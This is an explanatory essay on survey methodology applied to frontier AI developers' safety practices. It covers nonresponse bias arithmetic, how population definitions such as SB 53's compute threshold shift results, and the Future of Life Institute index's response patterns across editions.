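# How representative surveys of frontier AI developers' safety practices are, and how to correct their bias

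## What is surveyed and how a sample can mislead

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the current highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and wider lists add Meta, xAI, France's Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. A safety practice is anything a developer does to find or reduce its models' risks. For example, it may have outside specialists test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, or keep a whistleblowing policy that tells staff how to report a concern and protects them when they do. It may also maintain an emergency plan, with the technical means to withdraw a released model within hours, or monitor what its models do when staff use them internally.

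Outsiders see little of AI developers' safety practices directly, so much of the public evidence comes from questionnaires and voluntary reports. In a company questionnaire, such as the one used for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), someone answers officially on the company's behalf. A voluntary report is a company's account of its own practices, written to a common template without any legal duty. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, provides one such template in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, with questions based on the 11 actions of an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It publishes the reports in full but does not verify them. Staff surveys question individual employees, as AIWI, a nonprofit working on employee protections in AI, does with an anonymous questionnaire. Expert surveys mostly question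 people outside the companies but sometimes include people inside them.

### Should and do

Expert surveys usually collect opinions on what developers *should* do, while company questionnaires, voluntary reports and staff surveys mostly cover what they *do*. The results are easy to confuse because both kinds of survey give percentages for much the same list of practices.

In spring 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sent the best-known survey of the first kind to 92 experts in AI companies, universities and civil society. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 51 of them answered, a response rate of 55.4%. They rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs", such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds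 people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Ratings ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and averaged 1.39. For the average statement, 85.2% of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly. On several practices, including outside audits of powerful models before deployment, agreement reached 98%.

The survey is good evidence of what a group of specialists endorsed in 2023, but it provides almost no evidence of what companies were doing. Respondents favoured a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team, but the authors noted that the labs seemed to have none of the three, based on public information. Emergency response plans scored 1.6, but the authors found no public information on whether any lab had one. They thought it unlikely that labs sufficiently followed every practice, but said it was not always clear to what extent individual labs followed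 them.

Even as a record of expert opinion, the survey has limits, most of which Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. The sample is small. Their list of experts was probably biased towards people they already knew. It leaned strongly towards people with a track record in AGI safety and governance, and left out fields such as safety engineering and aviation. The experts who responded may have differed from those who did not. The abstract wording of the statements probably also raised agreement, since people can endorse outside audits without deciding who audits what, or when.

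The mix of respondents also affects the results. The sample included 25 people from AI labs, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society (respondents could pick more than one sector). Lab respondents gave an average rating of 1.54 and academics 1.16, so a sample with more academics would probably have produced a lower overall rating. That gap is uncertain, because the statistical test pooled all the ratings and so counted each lab respondent dozens of times, and the paper urges caution with groups this small.

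### Who is on the list and who answers

Survey researchers have separate names for the places where a result like this can go wrong. The *target population* is the whole group a survey is meant to describe. For safety practices, it might be every company that trained a frontier model in a given year, or every employee of those companies. The *sampling frame* is the list from which people or companies are invited. The survey methodologists Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, ask that the frame include the full target population and that everyone on it have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

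GovAI's survey instead used what it calls a purposive sample, meaning one chosen for the knowledge of its members. GovAI picked sectors, then organisations, then experts within them, and added some individuals by hand. The response rate of 55.4% is the share of the 92 people on that list who responded, so experts GovAI never considered do not lower it.

*Nonresponse* occurs when an invited person or company ignores the whole survey or skips particular questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that Z.ai took part in the questionnaire but chose "Prefer not to answer" on whistleblowing, which skipped that entire section.

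A survey with a respectable response rate can still be missing many answers to individual questions. In the GovAI survey, 20 of the 50 statements were optional. The 51 respondents gave 2,285 ratings, of which 1,530 were for the 30 compulsory statements. The remaining 755 average about 38 per optional statement. So roughly 13 respondents skipped a typical optional statement, and its result covers about 41% of those invited instead of 55%. Four of the five statements with the lowest average support were optional, including the proposal that labs notify other labs before deploying powerful models. Nobody knows how the people who skipped these statements would have rated them. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, requires a separate bias analysis for any question with many missing answers.

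*Measurement error* is the gap between a respondent's answer and the truth about that respondent, and it can arise even if everyone on the list answers every question. A company might report that outsiders tested its model when the testers had only two days with a restricted version. Respondents can also interpret the same question differently. GovAI's statements did not say when labs should adopt a practice, and the authors suspect that some people took "should" to mean now and others to mean as AGI approaches.

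### The size of the error

Nonresponse does harm only if the silent differ from the rest on the thing the survey measures. The error that then arises is *nonresponse bias*, and it follows from simple arithmetic. Call the share of the population that does not answer *m*, the average among those who answer *A*, and the average among those who do not *S*. The true average mixes the two groups in proportion:

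truth = (1 − *m*) × *A* + *m* × *S*

The survey shows only *A*. Subtracting the truth from *A* leaves

bias = *m* × (*A* − *S*)

or, in words, the share not answering times the difference between the average of those who answer and the average of those who do not. For a yes-or-no practice, the average is just the share of companies that have it.

In an invented example, all ten frontier developers receive a questionnaire about outside testing. Six answer and four do not. Five of the six respondents use outside testers, as does one of the four nonrespondents.

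| Invented case | Companies | Have the practice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Silent | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| All | 10 | 6 | 60% |

The survey shows 83%, but the true figure is 60%. The formula gives the same gap of about 23 percentage points (0.4 × 58.3). Every company that responded in the example answered honestly, so the error comes entirely from which companies responded.

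It also matters whether a headline reports the same six forms as a count or a percentage. "Five companies told us they use outside testers" is true, and five is a minimum for the whole population, because companies that didn't respond could only add to the count. "83% of developers use outside testers" is too high.

Groves and Couper show how the two parts of the formula trade off, using hypothetical figures for what households spend on clothing in a quarter:

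| Share answering | Average, those who answer | Average, those who do not | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $201 | $228 | −$1.35 |
| 95% | $201 | $501 | −$15.00 |
| 60% | $201 | $228 | −$10.80 |
| 60% | $201 | $501 | −$120.00 |

The second survey has a larger bias than the third, even though 95% of people answered it, compared with 60% for the third. A high response rate therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, because bias also depends on how much the people who answered differ from those who didn't. Researchers can't observe that difference. As *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of nonresponse in a 1980 US survey, puts it, they know how many people did not answer but have no measure of what those people would have said.

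Comparisons between groups can be biased too, because the errors in the groups' figures may not cancel. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that in both America and China, developers that answer are 50 percentage points more likely to have a practice than developers that do not. If 90% of the American companies answer and 50% of the Chinese ones do, the American figure is 5 points too high and the Chinese figure is 25 points too high. The comparison is then off by 20 points in favor of the group with the lower response rate. Comparisons between two years of one survey can be biased in the same way, since the average rises if the companies with the weakest practices stop answering, even when no company has improved.

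### Why more answers do not remove it

Seeking more responses reduces the error if the new answers come from companies unlike those that have already replied, but it can increase the error if they don't. In the invented example of ten companies, suppose the one silent company with outside testing becomes the seventh to reply. The response rate rises from 60% to 70%, but the share of respondents with outside testing rises to six out of seven, or 86%, and the error grows from 23 percentage points to 26. If one of the other three had replied instead, the share would have been five out of seven, or 71%, and the error would have fallen to 11 points.

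This is why the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reject the idea that bias falls linearly as response rates rise. If it did, spending more money and sending more reminders to raise response rates would be enough to reduce bias.

A larger random sample is less likely to miss the truth by much through bad luck, and the usual margin of error measures only this kind of error. Nonresponse bias isn't due to chance, so a larger sample doesn't reduce it. If the invented case were a hundred times larger, with 600 of 1,000 companies answering and the same proportions, the survey would still show 83% when the truth is 60%. But the textbook margin of error would shrink from about 30 points to about 3. The range from six answers was wide enough to include the true figure, whereas the range from 600 would run from about 80% to 86%, and a reader would feel justified in ruling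 out 60%.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, official vaccination records gave researchers a rare chance to check the accuracy of surveys. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley and colleagues examined two American surveys, one with about 250,000 responses a week and the other with about 75,000. Both overestimated first-dose vaccination, even though their margins of error were tiny. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that a survey in India with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated uptake by 37% on average between May and September 2021, while one with 2,700 responses that recruited people more carefully was off by 14%.

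*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the designers of one of the large American surveys, accepts that a large sample does not fix everything but disputes the wider criticism. It objects that the method used to criticise the survey leaves out sources of error other than a skewed sample, and that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. The first objection also applies to surveys of AI companies, which can be wrong for reasons other than missing companies. In the example of ten invented developers, if one of the five that reported outside testing does not really do it, the survey still shows 83%, but the true figure is now 50%. Half of the 33-point gap comes from the silent companies and half from the false answer. If all four silent companies replied truthfully, the response rate would be 100% and no error would come from missing companies, but the survey would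 show 60%, still ten points too high.

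## Choosing the population and the list to draw from

The bias formula starts with *m*, the share of the population that does not answer, and researchers can't calculate *m* until they decide which companies make up the population. There is no agreed list of frontier developers. California's lawmakers set a threshold for the amount of computing used to develop a model, while the Future of Life Institute (FLI) starts from a public ranking. Other researchers use the companies that signed an international pledge, or those that volunteered information. These rules produce different lists, and the choice of rule can change a result by tens of percentage points.

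### Computing power and revenue

California defined frontier developers in a September 2025 law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Any company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer, with heavier legal duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

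A start-up that has raised billions and trained an enormous model but has little revenue yet is therefore not a large developer, while a lab of the same size inside a rich parent company is one, because the parent's revenue counts too. According to a committee analysis of the bill (California State Assembly, 2025), legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, and also excluded models below the compute line. A company earning $300 million a year would have been a large developer under the earlier draft but is not one now.

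The legislature said it chose a narrow definition to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it accepted that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future. A questionnaire burdens a company much less than a law does, so a surveyor has less reason to leave out those smaller companies.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to which models are the most capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that these included models that advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's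 Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so most of the year's Claude models fall below its threshold.

Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since one model above the compute threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" leaves room for the company's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. The compute rule may therefore correctly include Anthropic but leave out many models a survey should cover. If a questionnaire asked about testing of "frontier models" as SB 53 defines them, Anthropic could answer truthfully without describing how it tested most of the models it released that year.

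The gap between compute and capability is not new. On his blog, the software developer Willison (2025) quotes the business-school professor Ethan Mollick, who says Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model, though future models would be much bigger. An equally efficient company that never attempted a giant training run could compete at the frontier without entering the legal population, and a less efficient company could enter it with a weaker model.

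One remedy is to lower the compute threshold. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has since June 2026 proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, because 10^26 alone can miss capable models. In October, when a draft bill with the lower threshold was circulating in Congress, the investor David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover far smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He was mainly objecting to regulating them, but including small companies also affects survey results. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that six of nine leading companies and three of 21 small ones follow a practice. The rate is 67% among the leading companies and 30% among all 30.

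Outsiders can't easily apply either line, because developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who meets them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Which companies such laws should cover was still one of the open design choices in November 2026, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

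Choosing developers by what their training achieves, rather than by the resources it uses, can also mislead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan's reply compared loss with scores on a capability index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. If GPT-4.5 and o3 had come from different companies, a rule based on loss could have included GPT-4.5's developer and left out o3's, even though o3 was the more capable model.

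### How FLI picked nine companies

Anyone can check a ranking of released models. For its Summer 2026 index, FLI used the Arena leaderboard as it stood on 11 April 2026. The leaderboard ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. FLI looked for companies with the most capable models then available, and for companies that had once had such models and were still investing in new ones. It also required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. The nine it chose were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

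DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when FLI made its selection, but FLI kept the company for one more round because of its sustained investment in research towards superintelligence. DeepSeek released V4 after the cut-off, so a later ranking might have made the exception unnecessary.

The Future of Life Institute grades each company against absolute standards, so the choice of companies affects statements about the industry but not any company's own grade. The nine overall scores average 1.27 on a scale that goes up to 4.3. Removing DeepSeek would raise the average to 1.38, and also removing Mistral, the only European company, would raise it to 1.52. The institute had sensible reasons for including both, and a reader who cares about safety worldwide would want them there. But anyone comparing the average with an earlier year's should first check that the list of companies is the same.

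A leaderboard also misses models that the public cannot use. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well ahead of the company's strongest released model. Anthropic is on FLI's list anyway because of its other models, but a developer that released none of its models would not appear on a leaderboard, however capable they were.

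### Signatures and volunteers

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies pledged to publish policies on how they would test for and manage severe risks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts sixteen original signatories and four later ones in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A survey that takes the signatories as its population can include companies well behind the frontier, because signing requires no minimum compute, revenue or rank, and it leaves out any leading developer that declined to sign. It also selects companies partly on what it is meant to measure, since a company that has promised to publish a safety policy is more likely than others to have one.

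By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies. Only five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) are among FLI's nine. The other seven are Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. METR recorded which policies set conditions for halting the development of a model, and eight of the twelve did. The share changes a good deal with the population:

| Population | Companies | Published conditions for halting development | Share |
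|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| All with a published policy | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| On either list | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| FLI's nine | 9 | 4 | 44% |

All four figures date from the end of 2025 and are based on the same published documents, so a company with an unpublished rule counts as having none. By July 2026, the four companies in the top row had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to Future of Life Institute researchers.

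Researchers often define the population by who volunteered, without deciding to. A researcher may take the companies that filed a voluntary report, as in the OECD's collection, and call them "AI developers". Every member of that population has answered, so *m* is zero and the formula gives a bias of zero. The percentages are accurate for companies that volunteer and should be labeled that way, because readers may otherwise assume they cover developers who never filed.

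A surveyor can use several rules at once by inviting every company that meets any of them, recording which ones each company meets, and reporting results for a narrow list and a wide one. The surveyor should fix the list, and the date of any ranking behind it, before sending invitations. Otherwise, the surveyor may be tempted to decide afterward that a company that did not reply was never at the frontier.

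### Companies, users or staff

Even with the list settled, the same answers can produce very different percentages. Suppose that three of nine developers follow a practice, and that these three are much larger than the rest. In this invented case, the totals are:

| What the survey counts | Total | At companies with the practice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Staff | 20,000 | 12,000 | 60% |
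| Users | 1 billion | 800 million | 80% |

The 33% measures how common the practice is among developers. It is the right figure for judging whether the practice has become an industry norm, or for assessing harms that one careless company could cause alone. The 80% is the share of users whose developer follows the practice, which matters more for harms that reach people through a product, such as a chatbot's bad advice to someone in distress. The 60% is probably the most useful of the three for a whistleblowing policy, because that policy protects employees.

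User numbers are also hard to measure accurately. One person may use several chatbots, companies may count weekly or monthly users, and a developer that lets people download its model cannot count everyone who runs a copy. For some risks, the number of users is irrelevant. A model used only inside a company has no outside users, so weighting by users would give no weight to how the company monitors it.

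Staff surveys collect answers from people, but readers often want to know about companies. In the invented case, about 60% of the answers in a simple random sample of all staff would come from the three large developers. If everyone answered correctly, about 60% would say that their employer follows the practice. Reporting this as "60% of AI companies" would nearly double the true figure of 33%. If the smallest companies have enough staff, the surveyor can draw the same number of people from each company and describe each one separately. The surveyor must then weight the answers to describe the workforce as a whole.

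A company can also be too large a unit. It may send its flagship model to outside testers but release four cheaper models without outside testing. It could then fairly answer "yes" when asked whether it uses outside testing, even though only one of its five models had any. Questions about testing should therefore name a model or ask how many of the year's releases were tested this way. They should also say which part of a corporate group they mean, since Google DeepMind's practices may differ from those of the rest of Google.

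### Lists of staff

To survey employees, a researcher needs names or some other way to reach people. The researcher also has to define the target population. "Everyone who worked on a frontier model in the past 12 months" includes contractors and people who have since left, while "current employees" excludes both. People who have left can matter a great deal to a safety survey, because some of them may have left over the problems it asks about.

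People who publish research papers are the easiest to find. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected safety papers from the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from a preprint server where the first author listed one of those companies as an affiliation. Of the 80 papers it found from January 2022 to July 2024, 50 were about improving human feedback or about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. None was about controlling models that might be working against their developer, so a list of authors drawn from these papers would miss any staff who worked only on that problem.

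A survey of those papers' authors would reach mostly people in a few research fields. Engineers who run training systems, security staff and people who handle incidents may never publish anything, and contractors may appear only in the acknowledgements, if at all. Coverage may be uneven even among safety researchers. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may withhold work that would help competitors or attackers, and that some kinds of work are riskier to publish than others. Papers show where people worked at the time, but some authors will have since moved on, and people who left before publishing anything are absent. Small developers with few papers would contribute few names, and this search covered three companies. Coding errors can also exclude relevant papers, as happened in the first version of the study before the researchers corrected it.

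Public profiles on sites such as LinkedIn reach many people who do not publish. But users choose what to write, and staff in security or other sensitive roles may write little or have no profile. A search for the developer's name would miss any contractor who lists a staffing agency as their employer. People who left recently may still appear as current staff, or may have already listed a new employer and dropped out of the search. At a small developer, two or three missing profiles can be a large share of the team. Searching only one site will probably also work less well in countries where professionals use other sites, which is a problem when comparing American and Chinese companies.

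A company directory should be the most complete list of current employees, including engineers with no public presence. But researchers normally need the company's help to get it, so they get no list from companies that refuse. Contractors may be on a separate system, and people who leave usually disappear from the directory when their accounts close. Small developers may have no formal directory, though a manager could write out the names in an afternoon. Using the company's own list can also make employees less candid, since they may suspect that their employer can find out who replied.

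Combining lists helps, provided the researcher removes duplicates so that a person on two lists does not get two chances of selection. The overlap can also give a rough idea of how many people are on neither list. Suppose one list has 200 names, another has 300, and 100 people are on both. The second list then includes half of the people on the first. If it also includes half of the whole workforce, the workforce is 600 people. The two lists together include 400 people, so about 200 are missing.

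Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other. That assumption is doubtful for AI staff, because researchers who publish may also be more likely to keep a public profile. If so, the overlap would be too large and the estimate of 600 too low. The estimate also excludes contractors who have no chance of appearing on either list.

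## Which companies answer and which stay silent

In the Future of Life Institute's index, a panel of outside experts grades every listed company, whether or not it answered the institute's questionnaire. The grades of companies that did not answer give a rough value for *S*, the average among nonrespondents, which the bias formula requires and most surveys lack.

### Four rounds of one questionnaire

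The Future of Life Institute sent 85 questions to six companies for its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Only xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent links to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. The response rate is two out of six, or five out of six if sending links counts as responding, so it means little unless the surveyor defines a response.

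The institute then cut the questionnaire to 34 questions and focused on subjects companies publish little about, such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the internal use of models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), companies had nearly three weeks to reply, and three of the seven did: OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. When the institute sent the same questions again that October, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also replied, so the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had five respondents out of eight companies. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also had five respondents, but out of nine companies. Meta answered for the first time, and xAI failed to answer for the first time.

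| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Links only | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Declined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Links only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Links only | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhipu / Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Not on list | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not on list | Not on list | No | No |
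| Mistral | Not on list | Not on list | Not on list | No |
| Answered | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

Z.ai is the only company that has answered every time, and DeepSeek has ignored all three of its invitations. In the Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that companies had shown almost no interest in taking part at first and that their later participation showed they cared. The response rate rose from 33% to 56% over the four editions, but it peaked at 62.5% in Winter 2025. It then fell because the institute added Mistral, which did not answer, while Meta only replaced xAI among the respondents.

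A shorter questionnaire may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind ignored the 34 questions in June 2025 and answered the same ones in October.

### Comparing the scores

The overall scores for Summer 2026, on the scale that goes up to 4.3, were as follows:

| Answered | Score | Silent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 |
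| OpenAI | 2.28 | xAI | 0.65 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | DeepSeek | 0.47 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Mistral | 0.33 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | | |
| Average | 1.83 | Average | 0.58 |

The average score of all nine companies is 1.27. Averaging only the five respondents would overstate the industry's score by 0.56 points, which is the share of companies that did not respond (four-ninths) multiplied by the 1.25-point gap between the two groups' averages. As letter grades, the respondents' average is a C− and the average of all nine is a D.

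It would be easy to conclude that weak companies hide and that surveys of developers always flatter the industry. The earlier editions contradict that:

| Edition | Average, answered | Average, silent | Average, all | Error from using respondents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.93 | 1.41 | 1.25 | −0.32 |
| Summer 2025 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.40 | −0.08 |
| Winter 2025 | 1.87 | 1.03 | 1.56 | +0.31 |
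| Summer 2026 | 1.83 | 0.58 | 1.27 | +0.56 |

In the first two editions, the companies that did not answer scored higher on average than those that did, so the respondents' average made the industry look slightly worse than the full list did. In Summer 2025, the sign of the error depended on Anthropic, which had the highest score (2.64) and did not answer. If it had answered, the respondents' average would have been 1.65 instead of 1.32, and the error would have been +0.25 instead of −0.08. If xAI had answered in Summer 2026, that edition's error would have been 0.36 instead of 0.56.

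A correction estimated from one edition would therefore have made the next edition's estimate worse, at least early on. In 2024, respondents scored 0.32 below the full list. Adding 0.32 to the respondents' average in Winter 2025 would have doubled the error.

Changes in who answers also distort trends. Between the two 2025 editions, the respondents' average rose by 0.55 points, which looks like rapid progress. The three companies that answered both times improved by only 0.22 on average, and the rest of the rise came from two high scorers joining them. The opposite happened in 2026. The eight companies in both editions lost 0.16 points on average, but the respondents' average slipped by only 0.04, because xAI stopped answering in the same edition in which its score fell by half a point. Anyone who followed respondents alone would have missed most of the decline. (The institute also changed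 some indicators and panel members between editions, so small movements may have nothing to do with the companies.)

### How far the grades depend on answering

The grades are a convenient stand-in for safety practice, but they depend partly on the questionnaire, because answering it is one of the things the panel grades. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute took one grade step, about a third of a point, off the transparency grade of companies that did not engage. Since the overall score averages six domains, this lowered a company's overall score by only about 0.05 points. The silent companies in that edition scored higher than those that answered, despite the penalty.

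In Summer 2026, "survey engagement" was one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. The reviewers choose their own weights, so nobody can calculate its exact effect. If they weighted the ten equally and gave full marks for answering and none for silence, answering would raise the overall score by 4.3 divided by 60, or about 0.07, far less than the gap of 1.25 between respondents and silent companies.

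Credit for filling in the form is still large enough to change the order of the companies. In both of the last two editions, the five respondents were also the five highest scorers. But Z.ai finished only 0.02 points ahead of Meta, which did not respond, in Winter 2025, and 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not respond, in Summer 2026. The credit could account for either margin, so the match between openness and safety may be less exact than the rankings suggest.

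All the grades rest heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it cannot verify what companies tell it. A company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing would get a low grade. If it also ignored the questionnaire, that grade would seem to confirm that silent companies are careless. Reviewers also treated missing evidence differently. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation either.

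A rough check suggests that differences in disclosure don't fully explain the gap between respondents and silent companies. The Current Harms domain relies more than the others on outsiders' tests of released models, and a company cannot improve its results on those tests by answering a questionnaire. Converting the Summer 2026 letter grades for this domain into points gives respondents an average of about 1.8 and silent companies 0.6, nearly the same gap as in the overall scores. Disclosure may still affect these grades, since the domain also covers privacy and watermarking.

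The other check is to compare companies that changed their behaviour with those that didn't. Anthropic and Google DeepMind started answering between the two 2025 editions, and their scores rose by 0.18 on average. The other five companies in both editions either answered both times or stayed silent both times, and their scores rose by 0.27 on average. DeepSeek gained the most, 0.65 points, without answering either time. Seven companies are too few to prove much, but if answering raised scores a lot, the two that started should have gained more than the other five.

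The companies that didn't respond in Summer 2026 probably had weaker safety practices, on average, than those that did. It is unclear how much weaker, and two objections to the grading apply to particular companies.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own. It releases its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that businesses can run the models themselves, and it argued that those businesses can add the safety controls they need. If so, users of Mistral's models may have protections that the company's grade does not reflect. The argument is weaker for practices that only the developer can carry out, such as testing a model before release or protecting staff who report concerns. It also explains a low grade better than it explains Mistral's silence, since the questionnaire has text boxes where the company could have made the same case.

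The Future of Life Institute wrote in Summer 2025 that its own methods were "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Zhipu and DeepSeek. The methods reward self-regulation and public disclosure, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture. Chinese companies also have less reason to regulate themselves because the state already regulates generative AI. Language barriers may also have affected the researchers' assessment of non-English documents.

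For the next edition, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 and Zhipu's by 0.50, compared with an average of 0.11 for the five Western companies. Some of that may have been real improvement. But a Beijing-based researcher also joined the panel for that edition, and both companies' scores fell again in 2026 even though reviewers still received the explanation. Changes in safety practices alone are hard to credit for half-point movements in both directions within a year, and these movements are nearly as large as the error that the four silent companies cause.

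### Respondents who skip questions

Counting Z.ai as a respondent every time overstates what outsiders learned from it. In Winter 2025 it chose "Prefer not to answer" on whistleblowing, which left 16 of the 34 questions (47%) blank. Five of the eight companies responded to that edition, but at most four answered the whistleblowing section. Some questions got even fewer replies. The responses published by the Future of Life Institute show that only three companies answered the question about deadlines for investigating a report.

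The Summer 2026 questionnaire added another way to skip the whistleblowing section, an option labelled "No changes since last year". Google DeepMind and Z.ai both chose it. Google DeepMind gave detailed answers in Winter 2025, which researchers can still use if nothing has changed. Z.ai's most recent response was a refusal to answer, so it may have no earlier answers to use. Three of the nine companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) gave new whistleblowing answers. Including Google DeepMind's earlier ones, usable answers exist for four companies, or 44%, compared with a headline response rate of 56%.

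Zhipu had been more direct in 2024, writing "Not convenient to disclose" in reply to at least six questions, including whether its leaders could put safety ahead of profit, whether it checked models for dangerous abilities during training, and what would make it restrict access to a model's weights. It did answer questions on watermarking and filtering training data. The missing answers are concentrated in some of the subjects that matter most for severe risks. A refusal on such a subject is a reason for suspicion, but recording it as "no" would treat that suspicion as an established fact.

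Some replies are neither full answers nor blanks. When asked in 2026 which parts of an emergency response it had in place, Anthropic ticked none of the listed elements and pointed to its published policies. A researcher who counts ticked boxes would record a missing answer, while one who reads the linked documents might fill in most of it. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute asked xAI about testing models during training for signs of catastrophic risk, and xAI replied that the question did not apply because its models were "not frontier". The institute had chosen xAI because it expected the company to build some of the most powerful models by 2025. A surveyor needs a rule for each of these cases before the forms come back, because otherwise the same forms can support several different percentages.

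### The first Hiroshima round

Voluntary reporting under the OECD's Hiroshima framework follows a different pattern. The first round, in 2025, produced 25 reports, and the OECD's analysis that September covered 20 of them. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the only companies that filed among the nine in the Summer 2026 index. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not file, although all three are based in countries of the G7, the group behind the framework. The index marks DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as based outside the G7.

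The three companies that filed also have the three highest safety scores. Their Summer 2026 average is 2.32, 1.04 points above the average for all nine. Among frontier developers, the Hiroshima reports are therefore even more selective than the institute's questionnaire.

If three of the 25 reports came from companies on the institute's list, frontier developers make up only 12% of the whole collection. A statement such as "most reporting organisations test their systems before release" could therefore still be true even if all three stopped testing.

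The OECD found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly in assessing risks to society. This is plausible, since small firms may not employ the specialists such assessments require. But the comparison covers only firms that volunteered to report. If the small firms that filed were unusually careful for their size, the real difference between large and small developers is bigger than the reports suggest. However, nobody verified the reports, and large firms have more people who can write a polished account of their practices, which would make the difference look bigger than it is. The 20 reports cannot show which effect is stronger.

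### Why large developers answer more

Over all four editions of the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered eight of the 16 questionnaires they received, and the other five companies answered seven of 14. Both groups therefore answered 50%, with no overall skew towards the big American-owned developers. The skew towards them is recent. In Summer 2026, all four answered, but only one of the other five did. In 2024, the skew ran the other way, as the two respondents were the companies that the institute described as smaller runners-up.

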